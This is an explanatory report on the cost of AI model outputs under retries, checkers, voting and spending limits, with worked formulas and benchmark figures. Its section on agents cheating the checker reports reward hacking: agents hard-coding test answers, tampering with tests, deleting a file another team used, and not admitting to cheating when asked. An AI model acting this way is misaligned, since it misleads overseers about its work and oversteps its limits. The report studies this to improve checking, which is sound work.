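| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | $58 | o1 | Reasoning | $8.07 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | $12 | DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | $0.21 |
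| AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | $20 | o3-mini | Reasoning | $2.03 |

Nearly every model could add two-digit numbers, so the model with the cheapest tokens had the lowest cost per correct answer. Accuracy mattered more on harder problems. On AIME, o1 cost far less per correct answer than GPT-4o mini, even though its output tokens cost 100 times as much.

Erol and colleagues also calculated how much each class of model lowered the frontier cost compared with what the other models and the expert could do. Reasoning models lowered it by 81% on AIME and 74% on MATH-500. Large models lowered it by 45% on BBQ and 33% on GPQA Diamond, and by almost nothing elsewhere. Lightweight models lowered it more than large models did on BBQ (75%), and so did reasoning models on GPQA Diamond (50%). The paper's abstract therefore oversimplifies in crediting large models with the progress on knowledge-based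 tasks.

The savings were smaller on 16 simulated customer-service tasks, the paper's closest match to everyday work. A human agent would cost about $2.06 per task. The best single model reduced the average cost to $1.22, and choosing among nine models reduced it to $0.73.

#### How much of the cost is the expert's?

GPT-4o's average cost on AIME was $14.01 per problem, although each attempt cost about a cent. Paying an expert $20 each for 21 of the 30 problems averages $14.00 per problem, so the model's computing added only about a cent (own arithmetic). On hard datasets, the frontier cost therefore depends mostly on how many problems go unsolved and what the expert charges.

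Eight attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 5% chance of success fails all eight attempts 66% of the time. At a cent per attempt, its true cost-of-pass would be 20 cents, but after eight failures the estimate would be the expert's $20 (own arithmetic).

The expert's fee also affects how the models rank, because it acts as a price for failure. When Erol and colleagues substituted Indian fees, which cut the price of an AIME answer to $4.55, DeepSeek-R1 overtook o1 on that dataset.

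#### How fast did the cost fall?

Erol and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the frontier cost between May 2024 and February 2025. The part of the cost above a floor, which the curve also estimates, halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024. The AIME figure is uncertain because nine months is barely long enough to see one halving. On the addition, grade-school and knowledge datasets, the cost dropped sharply with the first models and then levelled off.

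The models and prices are out of date. Models released since late 2025 solve nearly all AIME problems, so the expert has little left to do on that dataset.

#### Why majority voting didn't pay

In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times and its most common answer is used. Erol and colleagues tried three and four votes with the lightweight and large models and found no economic gain on any dataset.

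This result follows from the formula. A vote can only pick the right answer if at least one of its k attempts is right, which has probability at most k × p. The vote costs k × A, so its cost-of-pass is at least (k × A) / (k × p) = A / p, the cost-of-pass of a single attempt (own arithmetic). Someone who can recognise a correct answer for free should stop at the first one. Voting is useful when nobody can tell which answer is correct, a situation the framework leaves out. Erol and colleagues add that voting may also be worthwhile when time matters more than money, since the votes can run in parallel.

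Two other techniques did better. Having a model criticise and revise its own answer lowered the frontier cost by 25% on GPQA Diamond and 7% on BBQ, but not at all on the other datasets. Having it estimate how many tokens it needed and then answer within that budget lowered the cost by 67% on GSM8K and 50% on GPQA Diamond.

### Averaging over tasks and retrying one task

Treating attempts at a single problem as independent is reasonable if each starts from the same prompt and nothing carries over from the previous one. Applying one success rate to a whole set of tasks is riskier.

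*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which half the tasks have a 90% chance of success per attempt and half have a 10% chance. If an attempt costs $1, trying every task once costs $2 per completed task. The harder half accounts for 90% of the failures, so a second attempt at each failed task raises the completed share from 50% to 59% but raises the cost per completed task to $2.54. If every task had a 50% chance instead, the cost per completed task would stay at $2 however many attempts the user allowed.

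Retrying until every task is done costs an average of $5.56 per task, because easy tasks average 1.1 attempts and hard ones average 10 (own arithmetic). Erol and colleagues' method would give the same figure if the expert charged more than $10, since it calculates a cost for each problem before averaging. Dividing the average cost per attempt by the average accuracy gives only $2.

Huang proves that when every attempt costs the same, retries never lower the cost per completed task, and they raise it whenever tasks differ in difficulty. With two attempts, the proportional increase equals the variance of the success rate across tasks divided by the share of tasks completed. In the example, the increase is 0.16 / 0.59, or 27%.

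The effect is large in real runs. Huang took four recorded runs on each of 500 software problems, made by a GPT-5 model from August 2025 in the OpenHands scaffold, and calculated what would have happened if the agent had stopped at its first success:

| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Spending per task | Cost per completed task | Cost of each additional completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 | – |
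| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $1.32 | $10.14 |

(The costs per completed task for two and three attempts are this report's own calculations.) Allowing four attempts nearly doubled the average cost, and the last few completions cost more than 14 times as much as the first ones. In a customer-service benchmark run with models from late 2025, four attempts typically raised the cost per completed task by only 24%.

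#### A thousand dollars per correct result

When AA-Briefcase launched in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 cost $31 per task and 3% of its work was fully correct, so each fully correct result cost about $1,000 (own arithmetic).

This figure is accurate for the benchmark run, but it may not predict the cost of getting a particular task right. If every task had a 3% chance of success per attempt, a user would pay about $1,000 on average to solve any one of them, but one user in 20 would still have no correct result after 98 attempts and about $3,000 (own arithmetic). If instead 3% of tasks always succeed and the rest always fail, each task in the first group costs $31 and retrying never solves the others.

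The benchmark runs each task only once, so its results can't distinguish these cases. Artificial Analysis reports that no model met more than half of the requirements on 31 of the 91 tasks, which is some evidence that the difficulty is concentrated in certain tasks. The truth is probably between the two extremes.

The $1,000 figure is also calculated as if a report missing one requirement were worthless, when a person might fix it in minutes. It dates quickly, too. In July, Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5 at $22.30 per task, which would mean about $740 per correct result at the same success rate (own arithmetic). By early December, the model was no longer among the top 15 entries on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

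### When wrong answers are cheap to produce

Cost-of-pass assumes that the user recognises a correct answer at no cost, and that a wrong answer wastes only the money spent producing it. Erol and colleagues show how misleading this can be by instructing Llama 3.1 8B to answer multiple-choice questions at random. On GPQA Diamond, its cost-of-pass was $0.0002, against $8.07 for the best real result. Random guesses among four options are right a quarter of the time, but a user without the answer key can't tell which ones are right.

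Even a modest charge for checking reverses the order, making o1 cheaper per correct answer than the guesser. If checking an answer costs $1, a correct answer from the guesser costs about $4. An attempt by o1 cost about $0.25 and was right 74% of the time, so a correct answer from o1 would cost ($0.25 + $1) / 0.74 = $1.69 (own arithmetic, treating all questions as equally hard).

Erol and colleagues suggest excluding such guessers, shuffling the options and requiring the same answer each time, requiring several successes in a row, or charging for failed attempts. Benchmarks can also define success more strictly. In Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

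The human cost estimate also has problems. Artificial Analysis puts the accuracy of PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond at 65%. At $58 per answer, an expert's cost-of-pass would be $89 (own arithmetic), and asking the same expert again after a wrong answer would probably not help. Erol and colleagues also calculated the $58 by multiplying an expert's hourly rate by the time that skilled non-experts took.

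Erol and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may fail to solve very hard problems, and that their main results leave out checking, waiting, tool charges, and teams of people and models working together. An average cost doesn't show the risk of an expensive run, and a pass-or-fail score doesn't measure differences in quality. The models may also have seen the public benchmarks during training, which would make the results look better than they should.

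### Adding the cost of checks and failures

*HYPE-EDIT-1* (Chan and Allen, 2026) adds human review to the cost of editing marketing images. Seven models each made ten attempts at each of 100 edits, and five people voted on whether each result followed the instructions. The cost calculation allows up to four attempts per edit and charges 28 cents for each review, based on 20 seconds at $50 an hour.

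Seedream 4.0 cost $0.03 per image but $1.42 per successful edit, while Riverflow 2 cost $0.15 per image and $0.66 per successful edit. Chan and Allen attribute the reversal partly to retries, but retries alone don't produce it. Without the review charge, Seedream would still be cheaper, at $0.14 per success against Riverflow's $0.23 (own arithmetic). Seedream ends up more expensive because somebody has to review all its failures. Chan and Allen work for Sourceful, which makes Riverflow, so independent confirmation of the ranking would be useful.

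Users also give up. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, extend cost-of-pass to a user who checks each answer and, if it is wrong, either retries or does the work by hand. In the notation of the full-cost formula, with r as the probability of retrying after a failure, the expected cost C is

C = A + V + (1 − p) × [r × C + (1 − r) × R]

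Solving for C gives

**C = [A + V + (1 − p) × (1 − r) × R] / [1 − r × (1 − p)]**

If the user always retries and checking is free, this again reduces to A / p. If the user never retries, it becomes A + V + (1 − p) × R, which is the full-cost formula without the charge for waiting, for a reviewer who catches every error.

Sturm and colleagues, most of whom work at BMW, tested models from 2024 on questions about car manuals and vehicle defects. They assumed checking an answer costs 10 cents and answering by hand costs $1. On the questions about defects, a model without access to BMW's documents cost $1.43 per answer, more than doing the work by hand. Adding relevant documents to the prompt made each request more expensive but resulted in the lowest total cost, because people had fewer answers to redo.

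In this model, using the AI costs more than working by hand whenever A + V exceeds p × R, however often the user retries. With Sturm and colleagues' prices, the break-even accuracy is only about 10%, so the $1.43 implies that the model was right less than one time in ten (own arithmetic). The low threshold depends on checks being cheap and always correct.

None of these extensions includes the cost of a wrong answer that the user relies on. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), a study of models that review each other's mathematics, offers two formulas. The first divides the total cost of generating and checking answers by the share of problems solved. The second adds a penalty to that total for each wrong final answer.

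The choice of formula can change which system looks better. Suppose one system costs $1 per problem, including checks, and gets 50% right, while another costs $3 and gets 90% right. The first is cheaper per solved problem, at $2 versus $3.33. With a penalty of $10 for each wrong final answer, the second is cheaper, at $4 per problem versus $6. They cost the same when the penalty is $5 (own arithmetic).

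## When is it worth paying for another attempt?

Cost-of-pass assumes that recognising a correct answer is free and certain. In practice, software often runs the agent, checks the result, and has the agent try again if the check fails. These retries take no human time, but each one is another chance for the checker to accept a wrong result.

### Retrying until a checker accepts

Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, a the chance that the checker accepts a correct result, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt ends in a correct accepted result with probability pa and in a false acceptance with probability (1 − p)b. Otherwise the checker rejects it and the agent starts again. If the attempts are independent, the expected number follows from the same series as before, with the chance of acceptance in place of the chance of success:

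**Expected attempts = 1 / [pa + (1 − p)b]**

The process stops at the first acceptance, so the quality of the output depends on how acceptances divide between correct and wrong results:

**Share of accepted results that are correct = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]**

Suppose p = 0.3, a = 0.95 and b = 0.1. Then pa is 0.285 and (1 − p)b is 0.07, so the agent needs 1 / 0.355 = 2.8 attempts on average, and 0.285 / 0.355 = 80% of accepted results are correct. One in five is wrong, even though the checker catches 90% of wrong results, because the agent produces more than twice as many wrong results as correct ones. Here is how the figures change with each input (own arithmetic):

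| p | a | b | Expected attempts | Wrong share of accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2.8 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4.5 | 32% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 3.4 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 5.4 | 49% |

If an attempt costs A and a check costs K, the expected spending per accepted result is (A + K) / [pa + (1 − p)b]. Dividing by the share of accepted results that are correct gives the cost per correct result, (A + K) / (pa). This figure doesn't depend on b, the rate at which the checker accepts wrong results, so it can't show how well the checker catches errors.

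The price of error has to come in separately. Suppose a person will do the task for R if the user gives up on the agent, and each false acceptance costs E. Any accepted result saves R, whether or not it is right. Another attempt is then worth paying for if

**A + K + (1 − p)b × E < [pa + (1 − p)b] × R**

If an attempt costs $2, a check costs 10 cents and a person costs $100, the first example breaks even when an error costs about $477 (own arithmetic). Above that, even the first attempt loses money. Below it, the user should keep retrying until an attempt passes the check, because a rejection doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. The case for retrying indefinitely holds only if every task is equally hard.

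### Why later attempts are worth less

When tasks differ in difficulty, a rejection is evidence that the task is a hard one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, a paper first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*, model this with two kinds of task. They took the values from the small model Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It was right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which made up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The checker accepted every correct result and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following (own arithmetic):

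| Attempt | Tasks that get this far | Correct result accepted | Wrong result accepted | Wrong share of this attempt's acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 33.1% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% |

Nearly all the easy tasks are finished after two attempts, and on the hard ones the agent is more likely to produce a wrong result that the checker accepts than a correct one. If a false acceptance does as much harm as a correct result does good, the user should stop after the second attempt, even if computing is free. If it does twice as much harm, the user should stop after the first, and if it does ten times as much, even the first attempt isn't worth making.

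The success rate also falls in real runs with an accurate checker. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, an open-weight OpenAI model attempted 4,181 competition mathematics problems, and an evaluator with the reference answers judged each submission. The model solved 57.4% on the first attempt but only 37.0% of the remaining problems on the second, although it kept a record of what had failed.

Those retries were still worthwhile. They raised the share of problems solved to 78.8%, using about 135,000 extra tokens for each problem solved that a single attempt would have missed. Having three copies of the model discuss each answer before submitting it raised the share to 89.2%, but used about 5.5 million more tokens for each problem solved beyond the retries' total (own arithmetic).

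### Can a weak model catch up by retrying?

With p = 0.3 and the checker from the first example, a weak model's accepted results are 80% correct however many attempts the user pays for. Retrying the weak model therefore can't match the accuracy of a strong model that is right 85% of the time on a single unchecked attempt, even if the strong model costs 20 times as much. With the same checker, the strong model's accepted results would be 98% correct (own arithmetic).

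Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two sets of short programming problems, using the tests that came with each problem as the checker. They then used a much larger set of hidden tests to find which accepted programs were correct. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

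Weaker models produced more of these false acceptances, and even with an unlimited budget, several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested. For the Code Llama models, false acceptances rose slowly with the number of attempts, so more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the models differed.

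These models are all old now, and the experiments covered only short programs with human-written tests. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests. But the ceiling applies to any model, because it follows from b being above zero. Formal mathematics is the main exception, since a proof checker does not accept a wrong proof, so a failed attempt only wastes money.

The result also weakens the argument for simple retries in *AI Agents That Matter*, which the same three researchers wrote with two colleagues. The paper's cost comparison still holds, but its retries relied on the problems' example tests, so some of the accuracy gain may disappear under better tests.

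### Right once in five tries, or five times in five

If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, an agent succeeds at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises with k. A user with a reliable checker benefits from this increase. Someone who runs the same kind of task every week and doesn't want to check the results cares more about the probability that every try succeeds, p^k, which falls as k grows.

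Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes a benchmark that ranks models by the second figure, using 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents on subjects such as trade statistics and company finances. Each model answers every question five times, and a question counts as solved only if all five answers are right. At the launch in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 54%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 50% and Claude Fable 5 with 49%. The three were within four questions of each other, so their order is uncertain.

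Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 64% of single attempts. Over five attempts, it solved 81% of the questions at least once and 41% every time. If every question had been equally hard, those last two figures would have been 99% and 11% (own arithmetic). But the model nearly always solved some questions and failed all five attempts on 19%, so retrying could help only with the 40% it solved on some attempts but not all.

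Requiring five correct runs out of five is a strict rule, but passing it doesn't prove that a model is reliable on a given task. A model that is right only 55% of the time still gets five in a row about one time in 20 (own arithmetic). The rule also understates how often a single unchecked run is right. On single runs, GPT-5.5 was ahead of Opus 5, by 66% to 64%. Artificial Analysis prefers the stricter figure because an answer that is right only some of the time still has to be checked, and the agent was supposed to save that work.

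Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro both solved 20% of the questions five times out of five, but Sonnet cost $1.34 per task and MiMo cost $0.05. A user could run MiMo about 26 times for the price of one Sonnet run. The extra 25 runs would mostly add more answers to choose from, unless the user had a way to identify the right one.

### Errors that all the attempts share

Without a checker, a user can take a majority vote across several runs. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) tested this with ten runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on each of 480 tasks from banking, law and consulting. When all ten runs gave the same value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one run had the right value in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%.

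The attempts are independent only in that one doesn't affect another. They come from the same model reading the same files, so they can all misread a file in the same way. In the AA-AnalystAgent runs, the most common failure was settling on a wrong interpretation early and sticking with it, which happened in 57% of the failed attempts that Artificial Analysis classified.

VeriHarness, the system the paper introduces, checks the attempts against the source files instead of counting votes. One instance of the model investigates where the attempts differ. Another looks for evidence against what they agree on, for example that the source gives a revenue figure in euros when every attempt has it in dollars. A third weighs the findings, picks the best attempt and plans corrections. On five benchmarks, the system scored 6.4 points higher than a single run when both used Opus 4.8, and 6.2 points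 higher when both used Gemini 3.5 Flash. With the same files and tools but without this procedure, the model achieved only about half of the gain from picking the best attempt.

That improvement was expensive. The researchers spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 runs, so ten attempts at a task cost at least $38 on average, excluding the cost of checking (own arithmetic).

Adding more checkers has the same problem. Two independent checkers with a = 0.95 and b = 0.1 would let through 1% of wrong results, cutting the wrong share in the first example from 20% to 2.5% (own arithmetic). If both miss the same errors, the second catches no additional errors.

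*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) found such a shared blind spot when four models judged which rules a simple program could check. On regulatory text, 97% of the rules that all four called checkable were checkable. On one working agent's own rules, the figure was 83%, because the models tended to make the same mistake on them. The exact percentages are uncertain because most of the models were older and the reference labels for the real rules also came from a model.

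### What does each extra round of checking cost?

A checker that explains what is wrong can help the agent fix its work, as well as trigger a retry. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to a coding agent, using seven models from 2026. In the most successful group, a second, cheaper model acts as a critic. It starts with no memory of the run, tests the finished work and reports any faults, and the agent then revises the work. In one task, the agent had to write a pattern that finds dates in a log file. The critic tested the pattern on a line with the date before the network address instead of after it. The pattern missed the date, and the agent fixed the fault.

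The researchers then varied the number of rounds and critics on about 30 command-line tasks. The costs include the agent, the critics and all revisions, and the last column is own arithmetic:

| Set-up | Tasks solved | Cost per trial | Cost per extra solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 | – |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 | $5, compared with one round |
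| One critic, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 | $32, compared with two rounds |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 | $5, compared with one critic |

The first round of review was the best value. Without a critic, the agents solved 56.8% of the tasks. One review raised the cost by 13% to 25%, which works out to roughly $0.90 to $1.60 per extra solved task (own calculation). Four critics cost less than four rounds because the agent revised its work once, after receiving all the comments, instead of after each round. The critics cost about 14 cents per trial either way.

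The $32 figure is very rough, because half a percentage point is only about three trials out of some 600. The third and fourth rounds may have achieved nothing, or more than the average suggests. The averages also hide differences between models. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. If a person charges $100 to redo a failed task, even $32 is worth paying, provided the gain is real. For a task worth $3, only the first round is worth paying for.

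Telling the agent to check its own work was worse value than using critics. When the agent tried to finish and the scaffold prompted it to continue, costs rose by 60% to 76% and the share of tasks solved rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, compared with 6 to 9.5 points for critics. Extra checking can also break working solutions. In one run, an agent set up a code repository, deleted it to prepare for another test, and didn't restore it properly. As a result, it failed a task that it had passed without the instruction to check.

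### What does an accurate checker cost?

Checking a long task properly can cost more than many short attempts. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a checker for agents that act as personal assistants. Sauron marks each requirement in a list as met or unmet, and a separate model call or an exact comparison has to confirm each piece of evidence against its source. The researchers compared its verdicts with human verdicts on 2,586 requirements from 100 tasks.

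With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron caught 97% of the unmet requirements, and 94% of the requirements it marked as unmet really were. It cost $297.69, or about $3 per task if the total covers all 100 tasks. Gandalf, the next most accurate checker, cost $388.25. A checker given only the agent's final answer cost $76.09, but its F1 score, which combines the two percentages above, was 0.65, compared with Sauron's 0.96.

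Sauron's figures correspond to an a of about 0.97 and a b of about 0.03 for a single requirement. Tasks had 26 requirements on average, though. If the errors are independent and a result must pass every requirement, Sauron would accept only about half of all perfect results (own arithmetic). Using it to trigger retries would let very few bad results through but roughly double the number of attempts. A user could avoid much of that waste by sending back the list of failed requirements instead of starting again.

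A $3 check can still be cheap compared with an error. In the first example, a $3 checker could replace the 10-cent one and let through 1% of wrong results instead of 10%. This would raise the cost per accepted result from about $6 to $17, but would save money overall if each false acceptance cost more than about $65 (own arithmetic).

### Agents that cheat the checker

The value of b depends on the agent as well as the checker, because some agents look for ways to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write the expected test answers into their programs or tamper with the tests.

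The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often this happens. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model works through 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

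The rates below come from Gray Swan and from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column shows the chance of at least one cheat in ten attempts at the same rate (own arithmetic):

| Model | Runs with cheating | At least one cheat in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% |
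| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99% |

A user's own tasks may give an agent more or fewer opportunities to cheat than these scenarios do. But the last column shows the danger of retrying a task that the agent can't solve honestly. The checker keeps rejecting honest failures until a cheat gets through, so even if the agent rarely cheats, the chance of accepting a cheat grows with each retry.

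Cheating also makes an agent look cheaper. Suppose that in the first example the agent cheats on half of the attempts it would otherwise fail, and the checker accepts every cheat. The expected number of attempts falls from 2.8 to 1.5, and the share of accepted results that are wrong rises from 20% to 57% (own arithmetic). A leaderboard that scored answers with the same checker would show the agent as more accurate and cheaper.

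Rejecting a cheating submission doesn't necessarily prevent another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheating submission, 34% of agents still cheated. Starting each attempt without the earlier submissions would remove the example of cheating, but also the feedback that makes a critic useful.

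Asking an agent whether it cheated doesn't replace checking its work. The UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half of the time. A checker that examines the record of what the agent did is more likely to detect problems. Sanayei and colleagues planted faults, including simulated cheats and false claims of success, in 637 runs. Sauron, a checker of this kind, caught 97% of them and raised a false alarm on 2% of the matching runs without a fault.

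## What can an agent do on a fixed budget, and is that getting cheaper?

Spending more can improve an agent's results, either by letting it retry a task or by letting it reason longer, run more experiments or revise its work within a single attempt. What it achieves in an attempt therefore depends on when somebody stops it, so many tests set a limit and report what the agent did within it. The limit can be on tokens, dollars, hours, or the computing the agent uses for experiments.

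### Budget curves

Testing an agent at several limits produces a budget curve, which shows its score at each level of spending. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes two basic ways of comparing agents with such curves. One fixes the spending and compares the scores. The other fixes a score and compares the spending needed to reach it. Here are two invented agents:

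| Spending limit per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 20% |
| $10 | 50% | 50% |
| $100 | 52% | 75% |

A would rank first in a test with a $1 limit, and B would rank first in one with a $100 limit. A reaches 40% for less money than B, but it doesn't reach 75% on any of these budgets.

To save money, testers often run each agent once with a large spending limit and record how much it had spent when it first succeeded. If the limit is $100, the result reported for $1 shows what the agent had finished after spending $1 while working as if it had $100. METR recommends telling agents and people their budget beforehand, because someone with a day to solve a problem works differently from someone with a week.

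Without a limit on computing, a high score can become very expensive. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, limits how much computing entries to its contests can use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that outside those contests, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its model o3 on ARC-AGI at a high setting in 2024.

### How much do larger budgets help?

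*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models, dating from May 2025 to March 2026, with larger token budgets than benchmarks usually allow. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. When the history grew too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right.

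| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

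The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual token limits were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a lower limit and reports that raising it from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference.

The two largest gains are uncertain because their spread across models was nearly as large as the average, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. They also depend on a free and perfect checker, since a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model could not tell which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added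 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it.

Larger budgets matter most for long tasks. Researchers often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. For cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate, AISI estimated the horizon of the best current models at about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The larger limit also made progress over the past year look about 60% faster. In one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

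However, each further gain in success rate costs more than the last. In its cybersecurity tests, UK AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds five points, those points cost an extra $1 per attempt when the budget rises from $1 to $2, and an extra $32 when it rises from $32 to $64 (own arithmetic).

It isn't clear how far this pattern continues. UK AISI found no plateau up to 100 million tokens on two simulated network attacks, and going from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance levelled off past some number of tokens for models from every period it examined. McFadyen and colleagues saw both patterns, depending on the benchmark and the model, so the disagreement may come mostly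 from the choice of tasks.

Newer models also do more with the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in one of UK AISI's simulated attacks, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Most of the improvement between generations comes from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. On tasks that a model could already solve, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks.

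### Agents and people with the same budget

In 2024, METR's RE-Bench compared agents with human experts on AI research tasks. The agents did better on small budgets and the people did better on large ones. METR (2026) has since introduced a measure of this crossing point called the expenditure horizon, which is the amount of money with which an agent and a person would make equal progress on a problem. On a smaller budget, the agent would make more progress.

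METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that cutting the time by 1% takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR then ran six agents, starting from a record of just under 86 seconds set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The best expenditure horizon was about $3,000, which would pay a person for a 1.2% improvement (own arithmetic).

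Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only tokens would have missed most of the cost. METR thinks that agents with a better scaffold would waste less on experiments, but that this wouldn't change the horizons much because the agents' progress flattened out early.

An agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget won't necessarily beat a person on a $2,000 budget if it is run twice. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and a second run has fewer of them left to find. Cunningham (2026) claims more broadly, in *Expenditure on Agents*, that agents can do many tasks for less than a person would charge and can't do many others at all, and that there are few tasks they can do only at a higher cost than a person.

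### TasteVal and the budget for experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) limits the computing used for experiments but not the number of tokens. The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data. The model under test designs the experiments, a separate coding agent (always Claude Opus 4.8) runs them, and the model interprets the results. Each run gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and must finish within 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

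The main measure is a compute multiplier:

**Compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs for a score / chip hours the model needs for the same score**

If the model and the expert finish with different scores, the comparison uses the lower score, and whoever finished with it counts as having used all 40 hours. A model that reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours has a multiplier of 40 / 20 = 2.

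Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. Models have therefore improved faster at reaching an expert's result early than at going beyond it.

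Newer models are also more likely to keep improving their results late in the budget, which agents struggled to do in RE-Bench. After 30 chip hours, 43% of runs with Claude Fable 5.1 still improved, compared with 21% with GPT-5.

A dollar limit would have favoured the models much more. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including chip time, tokens and the expert's pay. It isn't clear what a model could do with the full $9,123. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 think for longer between experiments, the cost rose by 53% and the multiplier by 38%, but the confidence interval for the multiplier's increase included zero.

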